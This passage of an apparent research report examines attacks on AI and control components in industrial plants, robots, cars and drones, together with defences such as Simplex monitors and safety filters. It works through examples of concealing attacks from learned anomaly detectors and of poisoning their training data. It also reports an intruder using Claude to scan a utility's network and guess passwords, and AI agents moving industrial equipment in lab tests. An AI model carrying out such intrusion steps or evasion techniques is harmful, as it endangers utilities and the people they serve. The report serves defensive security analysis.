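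The commercial drones in the FlyTrap study are the clearest case of a small computer under time pressure. But the defences that failed ran on recorded video or in a simulator, so the drone's processor didn't limit them. They failed because the researchers had designed the umbrella with those defences in mind.

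## Evidence from industrial control systems

Conditions in industrial plants mostly change more slowly than those around cars or drones. A water tank can take an hour to overflow, so a check that needs a second may still finish in time. But the computers that run a plant are often old and far less powerful than those in a robot. Attackers have also damaged a plant that used no AI.

### How a plant is run

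In a waterworks, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that switches pumps and valves. The PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs. It also reports to a supervisory system, which collects data from the whole site, displays them on the operators' screens and archives them. Operators use the same system to change set points, the target values that the PLC is programmed to maintain.

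Hazardous plants also have a separate safety system with its own sensors, controller and valves. Its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, for example by cutting off the fuel when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the ordinary controller can't disable it.

Companies keep PLCs about as long as the substation relays mentioned earlier, because replacing one means stopping the process and retesting everything. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that new security features have to work with decades-old devices that support neither authentication nor encryption. An intruder on the network can therefore often command a pump or report a false reading without breaking any cryptography.

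Old controllers don't have enough memory for a large guardrail either. A mid-range Siemens S7-300 controller has a few hundred kilobytes of working memory, and a guardrail with 1 billion parameters needs thousands of times as much, even at 8 bits per parameter. Larger learned components therefore run on separate computers that receive the controllers' data.

### Advice and direct control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists typical uses of AI in plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Some modern PLCs run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Models on the supervisory computers check for early signs of faulty equipment, predict when machines will need maintenance or recommend settings to operators. Language models mostly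 run on the company's business network, using data exported from the plant. Manufacturers have also begun to sell language-model assistants that help engineers write controller programs.

Most of these components only give advice. If a maintenance model wrongly predicts that a generator will fail, the company may replace a part too early. A model that changes set points by itself can do more harm, because the process may go wrong before an operator notices. Google has used both arrangements to cool its data centres. From 2016 a learned model recommended settings to the operators, and in 2018 the company described a version that changed the settings itself every five minutes. The local control system checked each command against limits set by the operators before carrying it out.

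CISA and its partners advise plants to limit direct control by AI unless a person is involved, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation at defined thresholds. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

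A human operator is a weak safeguard if the readings on the screen are false. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. They also warn that people who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand. The guidance is voluntary, sets no maximum latency and describes no actual attack on AI in a plant.

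### How a learned anomaly detector works

The anomaly detectors introduced earlier compare each sensor's reading with an expected value. Some forecast the next readings from the last few. Others, called autoencoders, compress the current readings into a short summary and rebuild them from it. They learn to do this well for normal operation, so a large error suggests something unusual is happening. Neither type needs examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

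Suppose a detector monitors the inflow, outflow and level of a water tank. It scales each reading so that the normal range runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts the reading it expected. If the three differences are *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub>, the average error is

*ε* = (*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² + *d*<sub>3</sub>²)/3

The detector raises an alarm if *ε* exceeds a threshold, here 0.001. The table shows what happens when an intruder opens a drain valve.

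| Situation | Inflow error | Outflow error | Level error | *ε* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | no |
| Valve open, true readings | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0335 | yes |
| Valve open, false outflow | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0035 | yes |
| Valve open, false outflow and level | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | no |

Falsifying only the outflow reading isn't enough to avoid the alarm, because the level reading still falls while the two flows appear to balance. If the outflow and level readings are both close to what the detector expects, the alarm stays silent while the tank empties. With the other two errors at 0.02 and 0.01, the level reading can be wrong by up to 5% of its normal range without triggering the alarm.

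Monitoring more sensors can make a single false reading harder to detect. If only one reading is wrong and the threshold stays at 0.001, its error can reach about 5% of the sensor's range with three sensors, but 29% with 82, without exceeding the threshold, because averaging over more sensors dilutes the error. More sensors can also help detection, because a real change in the process usually affects several of them and the intruder may not control them all.

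### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues tested such attacks on an autoencoder-based detector, using data from two water distribution systems. One was a simulated network with 43 sensor readings. The other was WADI, a small physical test plant in Singapore, from which they used 82 readings. They measured the detector's recall, which is the percentage of readings it flagged among those taken during an attack.

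In the simplest attack, the intruder replays old readings from normal operation. In the other two, the intruder calculates new readings that fit the current state of the plant, either with full knowledge of the detector or after only watching normal traffic. The table shows recall for intruders who could falsify every reading and for those who could falsify only the readings that pass through one PLC.

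| Attack on the readings | Simulated network, all | Simulated network, one PLC | WADI, all | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Replayed | 0% | 36% | 7% | 64% |
| Calculated, detector known | 14% | 34% | 7% | 12% |
| Calculated, detector unknown | 14% | 34% | 31% | 36% |

Replaying old readings works very well for an intruder who controls everything. It hardly works at all for one who controls a single PLC in WADI, because the old readings don't match the true ones from the rest of the plant. Readings the intruder calculates avoid much of this mismatch.

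Operators could have caught a larger share of attacks than the low recall figures suggest. A detector with 14% recall could have flagged a few attacks throughout and missed the rest, or flagged every attack briefly. In the second case, an operator who took each alarm seriously would still have been warned of every attack.

The researchers also ran the detector live on WADI while they manipulated its pumps and valves in five ways. It detected four of the five manipulations when it received the real readings, and none when the researchers replaced those readings with calculated ones. An attack that hides each manipulation only half the time would still hide all four by chance in one test out of 16. The experiment therefore shows that live concealment is possible, but gives only a rough idea of how reliable it is. The detector had also raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of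 normal operation.

Limited computing doesn't explain these failures. WADI's recorded data arrived once a second, and the faster method took an average of 5 ms on a laptop to calculate a set of false readings. The detector had the same second available. More time would not have helped it much, because the false readings matched what it had learned. Authenticating the readings would have made the attack much harder, but the old devices in many plants can't do this.

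These results are several years old, and the neural networks were small by current standards. Newer work confirms the general problem but does not show how often it would occur in a real plant. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) uses a simplified model of water fluoridation to show that an intruder who falsifies both the commands and the readings can move the process to a different target while operators see nothing unusual.

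Attackers can find it harder to damage an industrial plant than to hide the damage. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes attacks that researchers had designed by hand for SWaT, a small working water treatment plant. Some had no effect because the treatment process was too complex for the researchers to predict. The paper's software instead derived more than 100,000 attack patterns from the plant's data, but that number doesn't measure how many would do damage.

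### Contaminated training data

An intruder can also corrupt a detector before the plant uses it. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added readings recorded during attacks to the supposedly normal data used to train 11 detectors. This could happen in practice if an intruder tampered with the plant's archive or someone mislabelled the data. They used recordings from SWaT and added between 1% and 10% to the training data. They also tried adding random noise to normal readings, which had little effect.

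The table gives results for six of the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of attack readings a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean data | Largest loss of F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | neural network, rebuilds a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 140 s |
| Autoencoder | neural network, rebuilds one set of readings | 0.87 | 0.30 | 117 s |
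| Nearest neighbours | distance to similar past readings | 0.85 | 0.65 | 264 s |
| One-class SVM | boundary around normal readings | 0.81 | 0.07 | 17 s |
| PCA | a few patterns in which readings vary together | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | how easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.00 | 4.5 s |

The LSTM autoencoder had the best score with clean training data but lost half of that score when only 1% of the data was contaminated. PCA (principal component analysis), a statistical method much older than these neural networks, lost very little. It was also the fastest to train, even though the neural networks had a data-centre graphics processor. However, with clean training data, PCA missed 31% of the attack readings, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

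The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to some detectors. Ozbek and colleagues took the added readings from the same recorded attacks that they used for testing. With 1% contamination, they added about one in every 20 attack readings. When checking an attack reading, a nearest-neighbours detector would often find a very similar one, recorded seconds earlier or later, among its supposedly normal examples. A real intruder who contaminated the archive with one attack and later carried out a different one might gain less. Ozbek and colleagues also tested only one plant, and they did not try contamination optimised against a particular detector.

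The PCA result suggests that useful checks can fit on very small computers. The detector used 44 readings, so its patterns fit in a table of at most 44 × 44 = 1,936 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the table takes up less than 8 kilobytes, and checking a set of readings takes a few thousand multiplications. Even an old PLC might have room for this, though the plant's engineers would have to test the changed program before using it.

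When companies train a detector together, one compromised member can corrupt the shared model. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) proposes checking each member's training data against physical limits before accepting it. This check could reject impossible combinations of flow and level, but false data that obey the laws of physics would be much harder to reject.

### Stuxnet and Triton

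The best-known attacks on industrial plants did not involve machine-learning components. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, infected Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while sending false readings to the monitoring system. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

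A learned detector that received only those false readings might also have failed. In tests by Erba and colleagues, replaying all the readings cut the detector's recall to between 0% and 7%. The signal from a separate vibration sensor, wired to its own alarm, would have been harder to falsify because it would not have passed through the infected controllers.

The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, attacked the safety system itself. Intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained access to the computer that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and tried to load their own code. Each controller has three processors that run the same calculations and compare the results. According to the security firm FireEye, which investigated the incident, a check between the processors failed and the controllers shut the plant down. The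 shutdown exposed the intruders, who could otherwise have disabled the protection and then created a dangerous condition.

The intruders could install new code only because staff had left a physical key switch on the controller in the position that allows programming. Turning the key back would have blocked the new code without using any computing power. The plant had separated the safety system from the ordinary controllers, but such separation protects the safety system only as long as intruders can't reach the computer that programs it.

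### AI tools in intrusions

In 2026, investigators began to report intruders who used general AI models against plant operators. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, describes an intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey in Mexico. The intruder had broken into the office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the control systems, recognised its importance without being specifically asked to look for such equipment, and tried many passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder reached the controllers. The firm concluded that the AI had reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed but had contributed no new method of attacking industrial equipment.

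In August, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists the old S7-300 series and modern safety controllers among the targets. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably still exploring systems and preparing for later disruption. Siemens replied that the warning contained no new vulnerabilities and that it had not seen an increase in attacks, TechCentral.ie reports. The two accounts are compatible if the scripts exploit known flaws and careless settings.

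The warning followed a wave of attacks on US water utilities, some of which did real damage. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives CISA's count for July. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns. *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security team Unit 42, which found that an Iran-linked group rewrote control programs and falsified the values on operators' screens. The group didn't need an unknown flaw because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

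It is unclear how much AI contributed to the disruption. According to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), the August warning doesn't identify who was behind the scripts. The water attacks could have worked without the scripts.

Laboratory tests suggest that AI could do more. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. The AI agents achieved every objective in eight scenarios, including moving physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised computer at the edge of the network to the control network. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets. Three of them produced a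 complete attack plan in about 90% of attempts, but nobody carried the plans out. Both firms sell security services. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat its test.

In all these cases, AI was the attacker's tool, and the targets were passwords, exposed controllers and conventional programs. No public report appears to describe an attack on a learned component in a working plant. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful attack on an anomaly detector would leave normal-looking readings in the archive, and companies seldom publish details of intrusions. But intruders who can reach a controller directly from the internet have little reason to attack an anomaly detector, and a small utility may not have one.

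## Flaws and attacks reported in machines already in use

Many robots on sale are as poorly protected as the water controllers that intruders reached from the internet, and an attacker can often take one over without having to deal with its AI model. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who bought a robot, looked for flaws and told the manufacturer. Criminals and armies have also attacked machines in use, mainly cars and drones.

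### A database of robot flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. The security firm VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. An attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example over Bluetooth. Only 8 required touching the hardware. The other 229 probably require an attacker who already has an account or a program on the machine.

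Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly describes other products. The table gives the figures for robots alone.

| Robot flaws | Number out of 255 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network with no login or user action | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effect on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

These shares count only the flaws that somebody looked for, found and published, and may differ a lot from the shares among all flaws that exist. Researchers have good reasons to look for remote flaws. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the Go2 robot dog, paid $4,000 for a flaw that worked over Bluetooth and $1,000 for one that required a connection to the robot's own network, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). Researchers probably also pay more attention to cheap robots than to factory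 robots that few of them can afford.

Each record counts once, however many machines it affects, but three flaws in a single model would count three times. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, counts once although it covers four Unitree models that share the same firmware (the software built into a device).

The database may be missing some flaws altogether. The study of robot lawnmowers mentioned earlier found 38 flaws in three robots, and its researchers chose not to request standard identification numbers for them. If the database lacks those flaws and none has a fix, adding them would lower the share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix from 49.8% to 43%.

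A confirmed fix is also an imperfect measure of safety. A manufacturer may repair its server without leaving public evidence, and a published update protects only the robots whose owners install it. The share of flaws with a confirmed fix was 90% for AI software, but much of that software is open source, so anyone can see the repair.

VicOne is closely tied to the group. According to the group's page on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the group's events. VicOne also sells robot security, which gives it a reason to favour alarming totals, although outsiders can check the individual records. The safety figure needs the most caution because it rests on judgement. Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues found in *CPExploiter* that 76.3% of studies of cyberattacks on drones and similar vehicles confirmed a flaw without testing whether it could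 cause meaningful physical effects.

### Unitree's robot dog and humanoid

Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes two flaws that he and a colleague found in Unitree's Go2 robot. Both gave root access, meaning full control of the operating system. The first required no login, and they found it two days after the robot arrived. When Unitree asked them to repeat the test on newer firmware, that route no longer worked, but the same day they found another that used the same faulty code.

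Unitree released patches in February 2026, about four months after the first report. It will probably leave the first flaw open in the EDU version, which customers buy to program themselves. Laflamme attributes this to that product's requirements, but the openness researchers want also makes the robot easier to misuse.

In August 2026, Laflamme published a more serious attack on Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range could get root access to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, without pairing or a password. A secret key was supposed to prevent this, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot.

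Paganini quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could then, among other things, spy, replace the learned models on board and disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). A hacked G1 could also attack other robots nearby. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far the attack would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the attack became public. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that the attack still works for someone with an account linked to the robot or who obtained its key earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware released on 1 September is said to block the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. A robot with old firmware may therefore still be at risk if its key leaked before July.

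### A military robot dog and household vacuums

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three serious flaws in the robot's control app. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and use its emergency stop without logging in. The Wi-Fi password was therefore the main barrier. With a modified app, an attacker could also join the operator's session unnoticed.

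According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the third flaw could let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An emergency stop sent over the same network would then be useless. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. quoted INCIBE as saying that nobody had reported a solution. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already announced three other flaws in the same robot, one of them critical.

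Shark's robot vacuums each logged in to the company's cloud service with a digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity. But the service let anyone with one vacuum's certificate send commands to other vacuums in the same region. A researcher tested this on two vacuums he had bought and used the first to gain control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, the attack also gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

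Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 of the vacuums sent a reply linked to the command feature. He did not take over those vacuums, so 674,000 is the number the flaw might have affected. Shark's maker fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and owners didn't have to install anything.

Other home robots have had similar problems. Fortune (2026) reports that one man gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a researcher in Germany controlled a lawnmower in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist.

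Strangers have also taken over people's robots. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that in May 2024 they used Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities to shout racist abuse, and used one to chase a dog. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords that customers had reused across sites.

### Why guardrails for the model don't help

In all these cases the attacker bypassed the model. When an intruder steers the robot through its control app, a guardrail that checks instructions receives none, and one that checks camera images finds nothing wrong. An intruder with root access can also switch off any guardrail on the same computer. A safety filter on a separate controller might still limit speed or force if the intruder can't reprogram it.

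Suppose a guardrail stops 95% of harmful instructions, but 80 of every 100 attacks come through the network and bypass the guardrail. It then stops only 19 of the 100 attacks. Doubling its computing power might raise that to 20 at most.

### An AI tool that finds robot flaws

The 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI* suggests that finding such flaws now takes much less expertise. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security firm, used its AI tool to examine Hookii's robot lawnmower, Hypershell's powered exoskeleton and HOBOT's window cleaner. The tool started with only each product's name and helped find 38 flaws in about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers themselves rated 30 of the flaws as high or critical in severity.

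The window cleaner accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range, which could let an attacker switch off the suction that holds it to the glass. The exoskeleton also accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from anyone in range. The researchers did not demonstrate an injury, and they identified two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws only by reading its code.

The comparison of times is rough. The researchers say the times are not controlled measurements, and a human operator guided the tool throughout and intervened when tests reached the manufacturers' servers. An independent human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. The paper also claims that finding the 38 flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of 33 hours.

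The paper argues that AI has helped attackers more than defenders, but it measured only attacks. Manufacturers could run the same tool before selling a robot, as the researchers recommend. In the hacking contests described earlier, neither side's AI agents had a clear advantage. Alias Robotics, which sells a protection system for robots, has a commercial interest in the claim. IOActive (2026), another security firm with a co-author on the paper, likewise says that the old barrier of expertise "no longer exists".

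The argument that attackers have an advantage after a sale is more convincing. An intruder can use a flaw immediately, while the manufacturer has to write, test and deliver a repair. Some manufacturers don't try, and Hypershell told the researchers that it was not accepting reports of flaws. AI saves about nine hours per robot by the study's figures, which matters little when a repair takes four months, as it did for the Go2. AI probably has a bigger effect by letting more people look for flaws in many more robots.

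### Limited computing or poor engineering

If limited computing caused these flaws, the missing checks would have been too slow or too large for the machines to run. The table lists each missing check and how often it would have had to run.

| Machine | Missing or faulty check | Where it would run | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | login before running programs | robot | once per connection |
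| Unitree G1 | ownership of the robot | cloud server | once per key request |
| Unitree G1 | length of incoming data | robot | once per message |
| Vision 60 | login; proof of who sent a command | robot | once per session; every command |
| Shark vacuums | permission to command another vacuum | cloud server | once per command |
| Hookii lawnmower | login; a separate password for each robot | robot and server | once per connection |
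| Hypershell exoskeleton | Bluetooth login; signature on updates | exoskeleton | once per connection; once per update |
| HOBOT window cleaner | Bluetooth login; signature on updates | window cleaner | once per connection; once per update |

Almost none of these checks would run inside a fast control loop, and two of them belong on a server. The main exception is verifying the sender of each command to the Vision 60, but a message authentication code (MAC) can do that quickly enough even on a small processor. Checking the length of incoming data takes a single comparison. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists the G1's weaknesses as missing authentication and writing past the end of reserved memory, a programming error known for decades.

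Poor engineering is a better explanation than limited hardware for the flaws in every machine in the table. Even the window cleaner, the most plausible case for blaming hardware, runs on a tiny Bluetooth chip whose maker, Silicon Labs, builds in circuits for encryption and for checking software signatures. The manufacturers were probably short of staff and attention. Laflamme praises Unitree's security team for its quick replies but describes it as stretched extremely thin.

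### Break-ins to cars

In the best-known remote attack on a moving car, in 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used laptops at home to cut the power of a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis. The driver, a journalist from the magazine Wired, had agreed to the test, but other traffic was passing him. The researchers reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile phone network, and from there the CAN bus that connects its control computers. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

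Later flaws were often in carmakers' servers. In 2024, researchers found that they could locate, unlock and start millions of Kias using only the licence plate number. They could not steer the cars or apply the brakes, and Kia fixed its website before they published their findings. A website has ample computing power to check whether a customer owns a car, so tight computing limits do not explain this flaw.

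Thieves have also used the CAN bus to steal cars. Researchers documented one method in 2023, after a colleague's Toyota was stolen in London. Thieves connect a device to wiring they can reach from outside the car, and the device sends a false message that the key is present. The shortened MAC described earlier would fit into the bus's small messages, so carmakers could have prevented this theft on existing hardware, though they would have had to manage secret keys in every car.

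### Jamming and spoofing in war

Armies attack drones mainly through their radio links. A jammer transmits on the drone's frequency, so that the operator's commands don't get through. With similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal is

*J*/*S* = (*P*<sub>J</sub>/*P*<sub>S</sub>) × (*d*<sub>S</sub>/*d*<sub>J</sub>)²

where *P*<sub>J</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and *d*<sub>J</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> are their distances from the drone. If the operator transmits 1 watt from 5 km away and the jammer 10 watts from 500 m, the jamming is 1,000 times as strong. The ratio rises steeply as the drone approaches a defended target, so it often loses contact in the last part of its flight.

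The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. In 2025 it reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming is only one cause, along with technical faults and pilot error, so these figures don't measure how well jamming works.

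Ukraine uses spoofing, the transmission of false satellite navigation signals, to divert Russia's long-range drones. Its air force regularly lists drones that disappeared without being shot down, but the number lost to spoofing is uncertain because some were cheap decoys that may have run out of fuel. Russia has responded with antenna arrays that suppress signals from the direction of the interference.

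Both sides now have drones that don't need a radio link near the target. In some, the pilot selects a target on the screen and a learned component steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that such autonomy raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, though this was not a controlled comparison. A drone without enough computing power for this depends on a link that the enemy can jam, so limited computing clearly helps the enemy here. But a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming with almost no extra computing.

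### Attacks that reach the learned component

When a weapon recognises its target by camera, the other side has a reason to try to fool the recognition. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. The tyres are a crude physical adversarial example, but her remark doesn't establish how often they worked. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers that had tyres on them. Pilots steered at least some of the drones by video, so the hits don't show whether the tyres would have fooled a model.

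In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed stopped until someone removed the cones. Their software may have recognised the obstruction correctly, in which case the protesters exploited the cars' fallback of stopping rather than an error in a learned component. The protesters needed no computer or knowledge of the model, and a faster onboard processor would not have prevented the attack.

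## Defences that fit the time available, and how they fared in tests

Judging what a scene or an instruction means takes too long for most fast control loops, but calculating whether a robot can still stop before hitting a wall takes microseconds. Several defences use fast calculations like this to limit what the machine can do when its learned component makes a mistake.

### A simple controller in reserve

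Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace the Simplex design to 1994, when engineers wanted to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts:

- a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, today often a neural network
- a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly, which may only be able to brake or hold a position
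- a monitor that decides in every cycle which controller's commands reach the motors

The capable controller normally runs the machine. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the simple controller can still prevent harm, but it doesn't need to work out why the neural network is misbehaving.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at *v* = 2 m/s, and its brakes slow it by *b* = 2 m/s². It needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 1 m to stop, so the monitor could apparently wait until the wall is 1 m away. But the monitor checks the distance only once every *τ* = 0.1 s, and the neural network may speed up in between. If the robot can accelerate by *a* = 1 m/s², the monitor has to switch as soon as the distance *D* meets the condition

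*D* ≤ *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance the robot may cover before the next check, and the last gives its braking distance after that. The three terms add up to 1.31 m. At 1.2 m from the wall, the robot could still stop if it braked at once. If the monitor waited one more cycle, the robot could be 1 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. Braking from there would slow it only to about 0.7 m/s before it hit the wall.

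A slower monitor can use the same rule if the robot keeps farther away. With a check every 590 ms, the switching distance is 3 m.

Nesti and colleagues tested a rougher version on a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The floor was slippery, so they found the switching distances by experiment. As the rover neared an obstacle, the simple controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When the researchers ordered the rover to drive at a wall at nearly top speed, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 ms between lidar scans.

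The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed limit from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, and the monitor slowed it near the walls. This was a mild test, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not count as a proper cyberattack. They had set small safety distances at the sides, both to avoid constant stops in the 2 m wide corridor and because the network never exceeded 1 m/s. The simulated attack raised that limit, which shows that a trusted controller isn't fully independent if its safety margins rely on a limit inside the untrusted one.

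In a second machine, a motorised pendulum that has to balance upright, the monitor also switches to the fallback if the neural network's answer is late. A latency attack then triggers the fallback instead of leaving an old command in force. The work budgets described earlier would make such switches rarer. Calculating how close the pendulum was to falling took less than half a microsecond, while the network's answer took up to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms cycle. The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, not what might happen before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say this never caused a failure, because they were cautious in estimating which states the pendulum could recover from.

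### Keeping the monitor out of an intruder's reach

A separate computer would protect the monitor from an intruder who takes over the neural network's software, but it would add weight and use power. Nesti and colleagues instead divide one chip with a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems side by side and keeps them apart. The neural network runs on ordinary Linux with an internet connection. The monitor and the simple controller run in their own partition, which has no internet access and is the only one connected to the motors.

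The isolation takes little time or memory. On the pendulum, the trusted partition used one of four processor cores and 256 MB of memory. On the rover, a message's round trip between the partitions took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 measurements. The main drawback is the engineering effort, because a specialist has to set up the hypervisor and assign each sensor and connection to one partition.

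The researchers did not try to break out of the neural network's partition, so it is unknown how well the isolation would withstand an attack. The isolation also depends on who can reprogram the trusted part, which was the weak point in the Triton attack.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the learned component in charge and corrects its commands one at a time. Engineers first define a safe set, which contains the states in which the machine has hit nothing and can still avoid doing so. When the learned component issues a command *u*<sub>0</sub>, the filter looks for the command *u* that

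minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>0</sub>‖² while keeping the machine in the safe set

In other words, it makes the smallest change that is enough. A command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

A control barrier function makes this quick to calculate. It is a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

*h*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*<sub>now</sub>

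where *γ* is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. The machine can therefore use up at most a share *γ* of its remaining margin in each cycle. If *h* starts out positive, it never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from a wall, so *h* = *D* − 0.2. The filter runs every 0.05 s, and approaching the wall at speed *v* reduces *h* by 0.05*v* per cycle. With *γ* = 0.1, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2*h*. The table shows what happens if the learned component keeps commanding 1 m/s.

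| Distance to wall | *h* | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot slows down gradually, which requires brakes that can decelerate it at 2 m/s². If it approached at 2 m/s, it would need 4 m/s². For a faster robot, *h* also has to leave room for braking, for example *h* = *D* − 0.2 − *v*²/(2*b*). Otherwise the filter may allow a speed at which the robot can't stop in time.

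### Filters tested in simulation

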